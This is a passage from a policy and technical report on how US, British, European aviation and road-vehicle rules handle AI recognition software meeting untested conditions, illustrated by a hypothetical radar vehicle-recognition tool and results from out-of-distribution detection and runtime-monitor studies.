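The second guidebook, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), appeared in September and warns that black-box components, whose inner workings testers cannot inspect, perform in unknown ways in untested scenarios. It also criticises requirements that are incomplete, too broad or impossible to test. Its recommended methods include adversarial testing and automated searches for the boundaries at which a system starts to fail. But it covers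 systems that act physically on their own and excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act". Only the February guidebook would therefore cover the vehicle tool, although a search for failure boundaries would suit the tool well.

### What the weapons directive adds

Department of Defense (DoD) Directive 3000.09 sets stricter conditions for weapons that select or engage targets with some autonomy. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must stop or request further input from an operator. The directive also requires the services to monitor, including after fielding, for changes in the design or operational environment that call for more testing. The services must carry out suitable testing whichever acquisition route a weapon takes.

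Some weapons are exempt from the directive's senior-level approval process but must still meet its test requirements. They include semi-autonomous weapons and defensive systems that intercept sudden or massed attacks under an operator's supervision. Patriot, as crews used it in 2003, seems to have fit the second description when it fired at missiles. That exemption covers only "materiel" targets, such as equipment, so it depends on the system being able to tell a missile from a crewed aircraft. Patriot's software failed to do this with the Tornado.

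None of this applies to the vehicle tool, because it is not a weapon. Analysts disagree about whether the directive should cover such software. CSIS would treat the whole AI-enabled kill chain, including the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as a weapon system. A more cautious view, published by Just Security, is that the directive needs tighter definitions but not a complete overhaul. Even CSIS's approach might not cover the vehicle tool if regulators counted only software that can go on to attack without a person's decision.

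The directive may soon change. As of March 2026, the Congressional Research Service listed its latest update as January 2023. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 required a new version by September 3 and annual reviews after that. DoD does not appear to have announced a new version since, though one may exist.

### How the safety standard rates software

The directive also requires weapon designers to follow MIL-STD-882E, DoD's general standard for system safety. Under this standard, engineers normally rate a hazard by combining the severity of a possible accident with its probability. For software, they replace probability with how much control the software has, because they can seldom estimate how likely a program is to fail.

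Software that could cause a fatal accident before anyone could intervene gets the strictest rating. Engineers must then analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety thoroughly. Software that only informs people's decisions generally gets a lower rating and needs less analysis, especially if those people can check the information independently.

Version E dates from 2012, has no separate method for machine learning, and suits the vehicle tool poorly. An engineer could read all the tool's code without learning how it behaves in snow, because its behavior depends on millions of learned parameters. The standard also gives advisory software a lower rating on the assumption that the person using it can catch an error, which an officer who sees only a map symbol cannot do. A safety engineer should therefore find out what the officer sees before giving the tool credit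 for human review.

### Fewer overseers and a faster schedule

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and end its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. Operational testing continued because the armed services' own test organisations plan and run most trials, but the cut left fewer people outside the services who can question a test plan. That matters more for AI than for most equipment, because the manual sets no minimum coverage and relies on reviewers' judgement.

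In January 2026, Hegseth made a broader change by signing a new AI strategy. The strategy (Department of War, 2026) lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate where they inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

Federal law requires operational testing before a major weapons programme goes into full production, and the board cannot waive that requirement. The rules on the independent dataset, OOD samples and adequacy criteria are in a departmental manual, so the board apparently could waive those. A programme might then run the legally required operational test using only data that resembles its training data. The strategy does not single out the manual or order anyone to drop these rules.

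The strategy also directs officials to arrange for the latest AI models to reach users within 30 days of public release. This target covers general-purpose commercial models, not specialised radar classifiers like the vehicle tool. Most of these models are generative, so the manual does not cover them. But if a targeting cell uses one to summarise sensor reports, a new version may handle unusual reports differently from the version testers examined a month earlier.

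Hegseth wants to judge projects by how quickly they reach users, how much people use them and how they affect missions. The first two measures would not reveal the problem with snow. An officer may use the vehicle tool every day in January without knowing that most of its tank reports are wrong. Mission effects might reveal the problem, but only if somebody checks after each mission whether the tool's reports were correct.

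Faster approval can also lead the military to rely on test results in conditions the tests did not cover. ExecutiveGov reports that under the September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone systems, approvers must use another service's existing test results when commanders face the same threat. They may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This avoids duplication, but two units can face the same drone in very different weather, so the rule works safely only if approvers treat a new climate as a material change.

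### What the auditors found

In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reported on how DoD carries out "Responsible AI", its policy for making AI safe and trustworthy. Officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department in February 2026, and thought the true number was probably higher.

The Responsible AI Division, which leads this work, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were still incomplete, according to Military Times. A council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. DoD agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. But officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the department was restructuring the office.

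GAO also surveyed ten parts of DoD about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main results:

| Question | Answers from ten officials |
|---|---|
| Will anyone continuously monitor the system's outputs after fielding? | 7 yes, 3 did not know |
| Has your office identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |

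Four officials also said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI.

The answers from the three officials who did not know about monitoring are the most relevant to untested conditions, because a unit that doesn't monitor its system is unlikely to notice when snow starts to cause errors. But some of the projects were at an early stage, so this answer may sometimes have meant that nobody had planned the monitoring yet. The risks that six officials reported are not necessarily a bad sign, since finding risks is one purpose of testing. The four who had found none may have had safer projects, or may not have looked as hard.

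Ten projects are too few to represent 378, and GAO warned against generalising from them. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before Hegseth issued the AI strategy, so it doesn't measure the strategy's effects. GAO's review concerned principles in a 2021 memorandum, and it did not check whether programmes follow the operational test manual. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said that people in the department regard the principles as important but that the principles are not a formal instruction. No public audit shows how many programmes keep an independent dataset or what OOD samples those datasets contain.

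### The argument over speed

Hegseth argues that the United States is in a race and that moving too slowly is riskier than fielding imperfect systems. He has called barriers to testing and data sharing "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. On this view, a long test programme also leads to deaths, because soldiers must do without a useful tool or use an outdated one.

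The department also claims that use in the field provides better evidence than formal trials. In an October 2026 letter about DoD's new approach to buying autonomous systems, Owen West and Max Strasiser said that competitions, exercises and combat would determine which systems grow and which the department drops. They added that commanders in the Pacific and Europe may need different combinations of equipment, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports. Their letter does not deal with decision support, but the strategy applies similar reasoning to AI in general, calling for operator feedback within days and updates faster than an enemy can adapt.

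Patriot's history supports part of this argument, because the software that fixed its clock error reached Dhahran a day too late. Early use can also reveal conditions that planners did not anticipate, as it did at Thule.

However, field use is a poor substitute for testing when errors are hard to see. Developers know immediately when a drone crashes in a competition, but they may not find out that a vehicle-recognition tool has labelled a lorry as a tank, especially if an attack destroys the lorry and nobody examines the wreck.

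Critics of the strategy dispute that oversight and speed must compete. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary, argues that the strategy turns oversight from a basic requirement into an exception that officials can negotiate away. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same as AI that works in operations. He said users need to understand a system's operating boundaries, and that this comes from development, rigorous testing and training. In September 2026 three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote that recent events had made them worry that agencies were putting rapid adoption ahead of effective governance.

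DoD's 2022 plan made the related argument that trustworthy systems spread faster because people hesitate less to use them. That is plausible, but officers trusted Patriot's software in 2003 even when its classifications were wrong. Neither side has published figures on how many failures testing prevents or how much harm delay causes, so public evidence cannot settle the argument for military AI as a whole.

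For recognition software, the conflict is smaller than it looks, because most of the delay comes from collecting and labelling the first set of images. Once testers have labelled images of vehicles in snow, they can run each new version of the vehicle tool on them in a few hours, and the manual already calls for automating such tests as far as possible. The 30-day schedule would leave plenty of time for that, but testers could not collect snow images if those 30 days fell in summer. If no such images exist yet, officials could approve the tool for summer use only and collect the images when snow arrives, before officers rely on the tool in winter.

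## How do aviation, road-vehicle, British and European rules treat untested conditions?

Civil regulators and the British Ministry of Defence want developers to state the conditions in which a learned system will work and to show that their data cover those conditions. Like DoD Manual 5000.101, their rules set no minimum figure for coverage. Aviation's AI rules come closest to demanding complete coverage, but they were still drafts in late 2026 and do not apply to military operations. The British rules do apply to military decision support and, read literally, would rule out approving the vehicle tool for use in snow until somebody had tested it there.

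### Why aviation engineers can no longer trace every requirement

Authorities approve conventional aircraft software by following a chain of documents from the requirements for the aircraft to those for each system, then each program, and finally to lines of code. If the requirement is to warn the crew below 500 feet, a reviewer can find the line that compares the altitude with 500 and the test that runs it. The reviewer can also work backwards from the code to find lines that serve no requirement and may do something nobody asked for.

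A learned model breaks this chain near the bottom. The vehicle tool might have a requirement to recognise tanks in snow, but no line of its code refers to either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the model's behaviour comes from its training data and that people cannot interpret its parameters. Code coverage does not help, because a single test can run the whole network. They add that engineers train models on powerful computers but install them on much smaller ones, which can introduce subtle differences.

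The training images therefore specify some of the behavior that written requirements used to specify. If the images include no snow, that part of the specification is missing, and a reviewer who reads only the code will not notice.

Aviation authorities have never set a failure rate for conventional software. They assign it a level of rigour, from A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic to E for those with no effect on safety, and rely on a careful development process. Pai expects them to require both a level and a failure rate for learned components. For the No Entry sign detector, losing the warning counts as a minor failure, which may happen at most once in 1,000 flight hours. A safety analysis allotted four failures in 10,000 flights to missed signs. An aircraft passes two signs on an average flight, so Pai halves this rate to set a target of at most one missed sign in 5,000.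 Checking such a target depends on how often each kind of input occurs, so the description of the operational design domain (ODD) should include those frequencies.

### The draft standard for learned aircraft software

Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard for learned models. The standard has two names, ARP6983 and ED-324. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to American regulators, the committee was then working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026. But in October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of December 31.

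The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It will exclude functions at levels A and B, where a failure could be catastrophic or nearly so. It will also not cover information security or human factors, such as whether a pilot would notice a wrong answer. EUROCAE plans separate reports on both.

Aviation engineers have also changed how they describe operating conditions. Escorihuela (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, starts from data, whereas developers of self-driving cars usually start from scenarios, such as a left turn at a junction in the rain. In this method, engineers list the parameters that define the operational design domain (ODD), sort the data the system could receive in operation into categories, and work out how each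 category affects the wider system.

For the vehicle tool, a scenario might be "a drone watches a country road in January". A data-centred description might instead give ranges for the depression angle, the ground temperature and the strength of the ground's radar echo. Engineers could then count the training images in each part of each range. They would see that no images were taken below freezing, even if nobody had written a winter scenario. But if they took the temperature range from the summer flights, its lower end would be perhaps 8 degrees, and the data would appear to cover the whole range.

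### What Europe's aviation regulator proposes

Under guidance that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published for civil aviation in March 2024, developers define operating conditions twice. The "operational domain" describes them for the whole system, and the ODD describes them in more detail for the learned component. For the vehicle tool, the operational domain might be "temperate terrain at any time of year". An accurate ODD would then have to describe how those conditions affect the radar image, including the effect of snow.

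Stefani and colleagues quote EASA's demand for "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set", which must be complete and representative. They found no standard method for showing this. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, also notes that EASA does not specify tools or processes. In a joint project, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace tried dividing the ODD into parts and checking that each part contained enough examples. But their case study combined only two factors, the mission pattern and the operating environment, and they judged the result by looking at a plot.

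The two demands can conflict because a representative test contains few examples of rare conditions. Developers can meet both by testing each condition separately and weighting the results, as Wiesbrock and Großmann recommend.

EASA's proposals also cover how a system behaves with data from outside its intended domain and require organisations to monitor performance in service, the agency told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, summarise certification guidance as requiring organisations to monitor environmental conditions during operation and check that they match the training distribution. This would detect the problem with the January flight, which a check against the written limits would miss.

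Involving a person does not automatically reduce the evidence a developer needs. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) says that tools used by approved organisations may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their outputs. If people rely on the outputs without this check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. An officer who sees only a map symbol and "tank, 94 per cent" is relying on the output, while one who compares every label with drone video comes closer to verifying it.

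Little of this is binding yet. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal in 2026 would connect them to the rules for particular parts of aviation. The comment period for a third edition of the technical guidance closed on August 12, 2026 (EASA, 2026). In September, EASA's conference paper still described both the specifications and the new guidance as proposals. Until the rules are final, EASA handles early applications through special conditions for each product, and it initially accepts no learned components at levels A or B.

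Even final rules would not bind the vehicle tool, because the EU's basic aviation regulation excludes aircraft while they carry out military activities. The tool also runs on the ground, in a targeting cell.

### Road vehicles: known and unknown scenarios

Carmakers have long used ISO 26262, a safety standard for faults such as a broken wire or a software bug. In June 2022 the International Organization for Standardization added ISO 21448 for hazards that arise when nothing is broken. BSI, the British standards body, says the newer standard covers functions that rely on complex sensors for awareness of their surroundings. The vehicle tool's failure in snow is a hazard of this kind, because the radar works properly and the software runs as intended.

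ISO (2022) divides scenarios into four areas, depending on whether developers know about a scenario and whether the system behaves safely in it. Applied to the vehicle tool, with invented results, the scheme looks like this:

| Scenario | Known? | Safe? | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank in a dry field in July | Yes | Yes | Keep the test evidence |
| Netted tank beside trees, often mislabelled in trials | Yes | No | Retrain the model or restrict its use |
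| Tank in snow, which nobody has considered | No | No | Search for such scenarios |
| Tank on pale chalk, which nobody has considered but the tool recognises | No | Yes | Find and confirm it if possible |

Once a tester writes "snow" on the list, the scenario is known, but nobody can yet say whether the tool is safe in it. The four areas don't include a separate category for this case. The cautious choice is to treat snow as unsafe until winter trials show otherwise. DOT&E reported a similar gap for Knifefish, the Navy's mine-hunting drone, which it could not assess in unfamiliar waters. If the winter trials find 30 per cent accuracy, snow becomes a known hazard, and the developers can add training data or remove winter from the ODD.

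The table of contents of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* lists separate evaluations for known and unknown scenarios. Carmakers can look for unknown scenarios by driving test vehicles on ordinary roads. If they drive a million kilometres without finding a new dangerous scenario, the same arithmetic as for a run of trials without failures supports an upper limit of about three such scenarios per million kilometres. This estimate applies only to roads and weather like those on the test drives, and it assumes that somebody would have recognised the danger.

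The standard also covers foreseeable misuse and handing control back to the driver. A car that reaches the edge of its ODD can prompt the driver to take over, or slow down and stop. With the vehicle tool, the officer already makes the decision, so the tool has no decision to hand over. It could instead withhold the label or mark it as unreliable, if it can detect the problem.

Like the American safety standard for weapons, ISO 26262 gives some functions a low rating because a person should be able to correct a fault in time. A perception model with such a rating can still miss a pedestrian in glare and create a hazard, which is one reason to assess performance limits separately from faults.

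The newer ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals specifically with AI. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. According to All About Industries' *Creating Trust in AI-Driven Vehicles*, ISO/PAS 8800 calls for evidence including requirements, datasets, test results, safeguards during use and monitoring in operation. The article describes the dataset as part of the system's specification, a conclusion aviation engineers also reached. It also warns against accepting a pedestrian detector because it is 99.9 per cent accurate. The remaining 0.1 per cent may be random mistakes, or it may include almost everyone who walks past in heavy fog.

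Both documents concern road vehicles and are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. An armed force could use the four-area scheme without adopting either document.

### Britain's JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) binds Britain's armed forces. All ministry staff must apply it throughout a system's life, and they pass its requirements to suppliers through contracts. Its examples include recognition software for surveillance and AI in decision-support tools, so a British version of the vehicle tool would fall within it.

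The programme must define the operating context and explain it to the operators and the official responsible for the risk. Its requirements must also state the distributions of the training and test data. For example, the programme would have to specify what share of the images shows each season, rather than just write "any time of year".

The most useful provision is the definition in Britain's JSP 936, which describes the approved ODD as the environment in which developers have demonstrated acceptable performance. Most other schemes define the ODD as the environment in which developers intend a system to work, so it can include untested conditions. Under the British definition, summer trials can support approval only for summer, so a crew that images a road in January is outside the approved ODD even if the depression angle is within limits.

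Under the policy, image data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Balance can mean including more examples of a rare vehicle than operations would produce, so that the model learns to recognise it. A separate team verifies the model with its own data, which it should collect independently where possible. Those data should include cases inside the ODD, at its boundary and beyond it.

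One of the checks is that, when a programme splits a single collection into training, test and verification data, each part has the same characteristics as the whole. This could give false reassurance, because if the data were collected in summer, all three parts would lack snow and still pass.

Tests must cover the ODD, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases. The programme should support its claim that the tests are sufficient, for example with coverage measures, but the policy sets no threshold.

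JSP 936 is stricter than the American manual about inputs from outside the ODD. Developers must demonstrate that the system handles them safely. For the vehicle tool, they would have to feed it images taken at 60 degrees and show what the officer sees. During use, units must monitor the environment, at a rate that suits the context, to make sure the system stays within its ODD. If the system behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

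Safe behaviour is not always obvious. The policy distinguishes systems that "fail safe" from those that "fail operational", which keep working after a failure. A recognition tool can usually fail safe by showing "unknown". If an air-defence system stops classifying objects during a missile attack, it may leave its crew defenceless, but if it continues, it may shoot down a friendly aircraft, as happened with the Tornado.

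The policy also has loopholes. Programmes can tailor requirements they cannot meet if they assess and manage the added risk, and older AI already in service has to comply only as far as possible. Senior boards must give the ministry annual statements of ethical assurance with evidence that auditors can check, but this oversight is internal. Public documents do not show how many British systems have an approved ODD or how often units find that they have left one.

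### The EU AI Act and NATO

The EU's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. Its main technical requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, policing or the safety functions of certain products. The provider, usually the firm that develops the system and puts it on the market, states the system's intended purpose.

Article 10 requires training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete for the system's intended purpose. The data must reflect the geographical and other settings in which people will use the system, so a provider selling an outdoor system in Finland would struggle to justify a dataset without snow. Providers must also look for gaps in the data that could prevent compliance.

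Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy, and the system must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in its surroundings, which can include having backup plans. Providers must also protect systems against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The Act does not require a system to shut down when it meets unfamiliar conditions, but organisations that use it must monitor it and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

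None of this applies to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the use, so a private firm that builds a tool only for an army is exempt too. If a police force later used the vehicle tool to watch for smugglers' lorries, the exclusion would no longer cover that use, but the high-risk duties would apply only if it fell into one of the Act's high-risk categories.

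Even civil providers do not have to meet these duties yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Aviation is handled separately under Article 108, which makes the EU take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to those requirements.

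NATO's agreed principles for the responsible use of AI call for testing within well-defined uses, but they are not a certification scheme. A NATO certification standard for responsible AI was still in development in November 2024, according to the British policy.

### Four questions, four regimes

The aviation row combines EASA's guidance and proposals, because the draft industry standard is meant to help developers meet such rules.

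| Regime | Who defines the conditions? | What coverage evidence? | What happens outside them? | Does it bind military systems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European aviation (proposed) | Developer seeking approval | Complete and representative test data for the whole ODD | Developer accounts for behaviour there and monitors use | No |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Manufacturer | Evaluation of known scenarios and a search for unknown ones | Measures such as a handover to the driver | No, and voluntary for carmakers |
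| JSP 936 | Defence programme and its suppliers | Tests across the ODD and its boundaries, with coverage measures advised | Developer demonstrates safe behaviour, and users monitor conditions | Yes, in Britain |
| EU AI Act (duties delayed) | Provider | Representative data, as complete as possible for the purpose | Users monitor and suspend use if there is a serious risk | No, if the use is exclusively military |

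In every row, the party that defines the conditions also pays for testing in them, so it has a reason to define them narrowly. Narrow definitions do little harm if that party tells users about the limits. An airline can cancel a flight in weather its equipment cannot handle. But a commander who learns in December that the vehicle tool is not approved for snow may have to use it anyway or go without.

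### Do civil methods work against an enemy?

Rain affects a car's camera by chance, but an enemy deliberately looks for weaknesses in a recognition model. Suppose the vehicle tool recognises 95 per cent of tanks in the open and 40 per cent of those under netting beside trees. If one tank in 20 is under netting, the tool recognises about 92 per cent overall. If an enemy learned of the weakness and hid nine tanks in ten this way, the figure would drop to about 46 per cent.

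Commanders therefore need to know the worst result as well as the average for conditions that an enemy can choose. This makes aviation's demand for completeness more useful to them than an argument from kilometres driven, which assumes that future traffic will resemble past traffic. Completeness requires a test in every part of the ODD, however rare that part is in peacetime.

The civil standards also leave out much hostile behaviour on purpose. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use (ISO, 2022). Tyres on a bomber's wings fit neither exclusion well, since nobody has hacked or misused the software. The standard's general method could still treat them as a sensing problem, but test drives would not find a disguise that the enemy keeps for wartime. JSP 936 covers this better because it tells programmes to analyse adversaries'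 predictable behaviour and to assure performance where hostile action could push a system outside its ODD.

A carmaker can collect data by filming millions of pedestrians, but an armed force may have only a few pictures of an enemy's newest launcher. The first American approvals also involve much easier problems. Collins Aerospace persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration to accept a method for certifying a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, and a pilot decides whether to follow its suggestions. Engineers could presumably run that algorithm to get the right answer for any test input, but no algorithm can supply the right radar image of a launcher that nobody has measured.

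Simulation can help, but the UK Ministry of Defence warns programmes to validate synthetic data by how the model uses it, because a model may rely on different features from those a person would use. The French radar researchers did this when they judged simulators by the accuracy of models trained on the simulated images.

Civil regulators can refuse approval when there is still too little evidence. JSP 936 also says that some uses will carry too much risk, but it lets a programme argue that AI is no riskier than the method it replaces. That test is sensible when the alternative is tired analysts sorting thousands of images. But it requires measuring the analysts in the same conditions as the AI, and the published Maven comparison had no figure for people in bad weather.

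Civil safety depends partly on learning from other people's accidents, which secrecy makes harder. EASA wants systems to record data for investigators, and airlines and manufacturers can learn from published accident reports. Under JSP 936, a model trained on classified data must have at least the same classification as those data, so outside researchers cannot examine it and allies may not be able to either. Armed forces can still apply the civil methods in secret, using assessors with security clearance who work outside the programme. They can also count the conditions a test suite does not cover without publishing them.

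Civil evidence can also save military testers some work. JSP 936 advises programmes to use civil standards where possible and then address the "military delta", the additional demands of military use. For civil robots and autonomous systems bought for defence, programmes must identify this delta in the ODD and test for it.

Civil tests can cover most pairs of military conditions but few of the full combinations. Suppose a civil version of the vehicle tool has passed tests in every combination of ground surface, surroundings, side of the vehicle and depression angle from the earlier list, which makes 4 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 240 combinations, all without jamming or concealment. Military use adds one new level of jamming and two of concealment, raising the total to 1,440. The civil tests already contain 128 of the 181 possible pairs of conditions, or 71 per cent, but only a sixth of the full combinations.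 For example, testing the tool on a vehicle under a net in a dry field would not show how it performs when the net is covered in snow.

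## Can a system or its operators notice that conditions have left the tested range?

Software can reliably detect that a measured condition, such as the viewing angle, has passed a written limit. It is less reliable at detecting unfamiliar images, and even less reliable at predicting which of them the model will get wrong. Operators catch some of the remaining errors, mainly when they have their own view of the target and time to study it.

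A runtime monitor is a component that checks during use whether conditions have left the tested range. It can examine the operating conditions, the input data or the model's answers.

### Checking conditions against written limits

The simplest monitor compares measurements with the operational design domain (ODD). For the vehicle tool, it would calculate the depression angle for each patch from the navigation data and warn the crew if the angle was outside the permitted range. Similar rules could check the noise level in the radar receiver, which rises under jamming, or the visibility reported to a camera crew. Engineers can verify these short rules much more thoroughly than they can a neural network.

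These rules would miss the January flight because it is within the written limits. A temperature limit taken from the test flights would catch it and is probably the simplest protection against the lack of snow in the tests, but the monitor would need a temperature reading.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for software that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. The operational design domain (ODD) required clear daylight without fog or rain, but the monitor could check only the aircraft's position and attitude because the image files contained no weather data.

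### Scoring how unfamiliar an image is

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how much each input differs from a set of reference data and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. It does not need a list of conditions. Some detectors use simple image properties, such as brightness or the number of edges, while others use the network's internal responses.

A common detector of the second kind, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2022, measures the distance to the nearest familiar images:

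z = φ(x) / length of φ(x)

d(x) = distance from z to its k-th nearest neighbour among the reference images

raise an alarm if d(x) > T.

Here φ(x) is the list of numbers that the network's last hidden layer produces for image x. Dividing φ(x) by its vector length keeps the relative sizes of these numbers and removes their overall scale. To set the threshold T, engineers calculate d for every reference image, sort the results and choose what share of familiar images they will accept flagging by mistake. With 10,000 reference images and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, T is the 9,900th smallest distance.

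This procedure sets the false-alarm rate, at least for images like those in the reference set, but it uses no unfamiliar images, so it does not determine how many of them the detector will catch.

### A test on radar images

In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, a study from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) applied this detector to radar images of vehicles. They trained a small network to recognise ten vehicle types from simulated images with heavy random noise added, which helps such networks cope with measured images. They trained it 50 times from different starting points and examined four of the resulting models closely. The table gives the range across those four, with k set to 1.

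| Test images | Flagged as OOD (per cent) | Labelled correctly (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise, as in training | 1.3 to 1.6 | 93.7 to 96.1 |
| Simulated, without noise | 48.3 to 92.0 | 91.0 to 99.1 |
| Measured, at 13.5° to 17.5° | 15.8 to 32.1 | 69.0 to 87.2 |
| Measured, at about 30° | 81.6 to 95.6 | 26.3 to 80.7 |

The detector also flagged every ordinary photograph and every patch of pure noise, which were the most obvious differences. But it flagged about half or more of the clean simulated images, although the models labelled nearly all of them correctly. Those images were unfamiliar because they lacked the noise, which probably also made them easier to recognise. The detector flagged fewer of the measured images at low angles, even though the models made more errors on them.

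At 30 degrees, one model labelled 81 per cent of the images correctly and another 26 per cent, but the detector flagged most images for both. The set had only 114 images of two vehicle types, so these percentages are rough.

The alarms were somewhat informative. On measured images at low angles, the models correctly labelled 76 to 92 per cent of the unflagged images and 52 to 78 per cent of the flagged ones. Still, an officer who discarded every flagged image would have lost more correct labels than incorrect ones. Rainey and colleagues conclude that their OOD detector is not a good substitute for measuring accuracy.

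The difficulty extends beyond radar. *RS-OOD* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes existing detection methods as poorly suited to aerial and satellite imagery in general, partly because data are scarce and scenes contain structure at many scales.

### Checking the answers

A third kind of monitor looks for signs of error after the model has processed the image. The easiest sign to use is a low confidence score, but confidence can stay high when conditions change. Engineers can also run several models and flag any disagreement, although this misses errors that the models share.

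Consistency checks use knowledge about the world instead. If the vehicle tool labels one parked vehicle a tank on the first pass and a lorry on the second, at least one label is wrong. If it labels a 10-metre shape as a type of personnel carrier that is 6 metres long, either the label or the scale is wrong. These checks catch only errors that break a known rule, so they miss a lorry that the tool labels a tank on every pass.

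Dario and colleagues also include in this group detectors that monitor the network's internal responses. An unusual response may result from an unusual image or from the model's error on an ordinary one, and the detector can't distinguish between the two.

### Three monitors on a landing approach

Dario and colleagues then tested one monitor of each kind on the runway software. They trained it on synthetic images of 22 runways, used five more for tuning, and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. The first monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude. The second flagged images with extreme brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values or amount of edges. The third compared the network's internal responses with its responses to correct detections in training. An image counted as an error if the software missed the runway, placed it badly or reported one that wasn't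 there.

| Monitors in use | Errors that got through (per cent of all images) | Correct answers rejected (per cent of all images) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 0 |
| Conditions | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Image properties | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Internal responses | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together the monitors stopped about half the errors, but they rejected 41 per cent of all images to do so. Rejecting the same number at random would have reduced the errors from 20.2 to about 12 per cent, so the monitors did only a percentage point or two better than chance. The monitor of internal responses was the best targeted. About 38 per cent of the images it rejected were errors, compared with 22 per cent for the conditions monitor and 20 per cent of all images. The conditions monitor, however, is meant to keep the software within its stated limits, whether or not the software would fail outside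 them.

The researchers also degraded the test images with simulated fog, blur, noise and excess brightness. In medium fog the software made errors on 26 per cent of images. The image monitor stopped three quarters of those errors, but it also rejected correct answers on 59 per cent of all images. Under the strongest noise it rejected every answer, which was reasonable because 82 per cent of them were wrong. Under a medium "frosted" blur the monitor stopped fewer than one error in six, presumably because the blur barely changed the four properties it measured.

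Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors of this kind still reject too many good answers for safety-critical systems. They chose simple monitors, and better ones may reject fewer good answers.

### Why no detector can work for everything

Part of the difficulty is mathematical. If a share π of the inputs in service is unfamiliar, a detector's overall error is

R = (1 − π) × error on familiar inputs + π × error on unfamiliar inputs.

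Developers can estimate the first error from their data, but they have no data for the second. Theorists therefore study when a detector trained only on familiar inputs is certain to approach the lowest possible R as its training set grows. They call OOD detection "learnable" in those cases.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied inputs from classes that are missing from the training data, such as a launcher the vehicle tool has never seen. They proved that detection is not learnable in general if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. For example, a netted launcher might produce the same radar patch as a netted lorry, and no detector could be right about both. They also found cases where detection is not learnable even without overlap, and they advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

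Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened that second result. Their definition ignores class labels, so it covers snow as well as new launchers. Suppose, for example, that the training images were taken at 20 and 30 degrees, and a new one arrives from 25 degrees. It may be a familiar kind of image that the developers did not collect, or it may be out of distribution. Any finite set of images leaves gaps like this, and developers cannot tell from the images alone whether a new image that falls in a gap is familiar.

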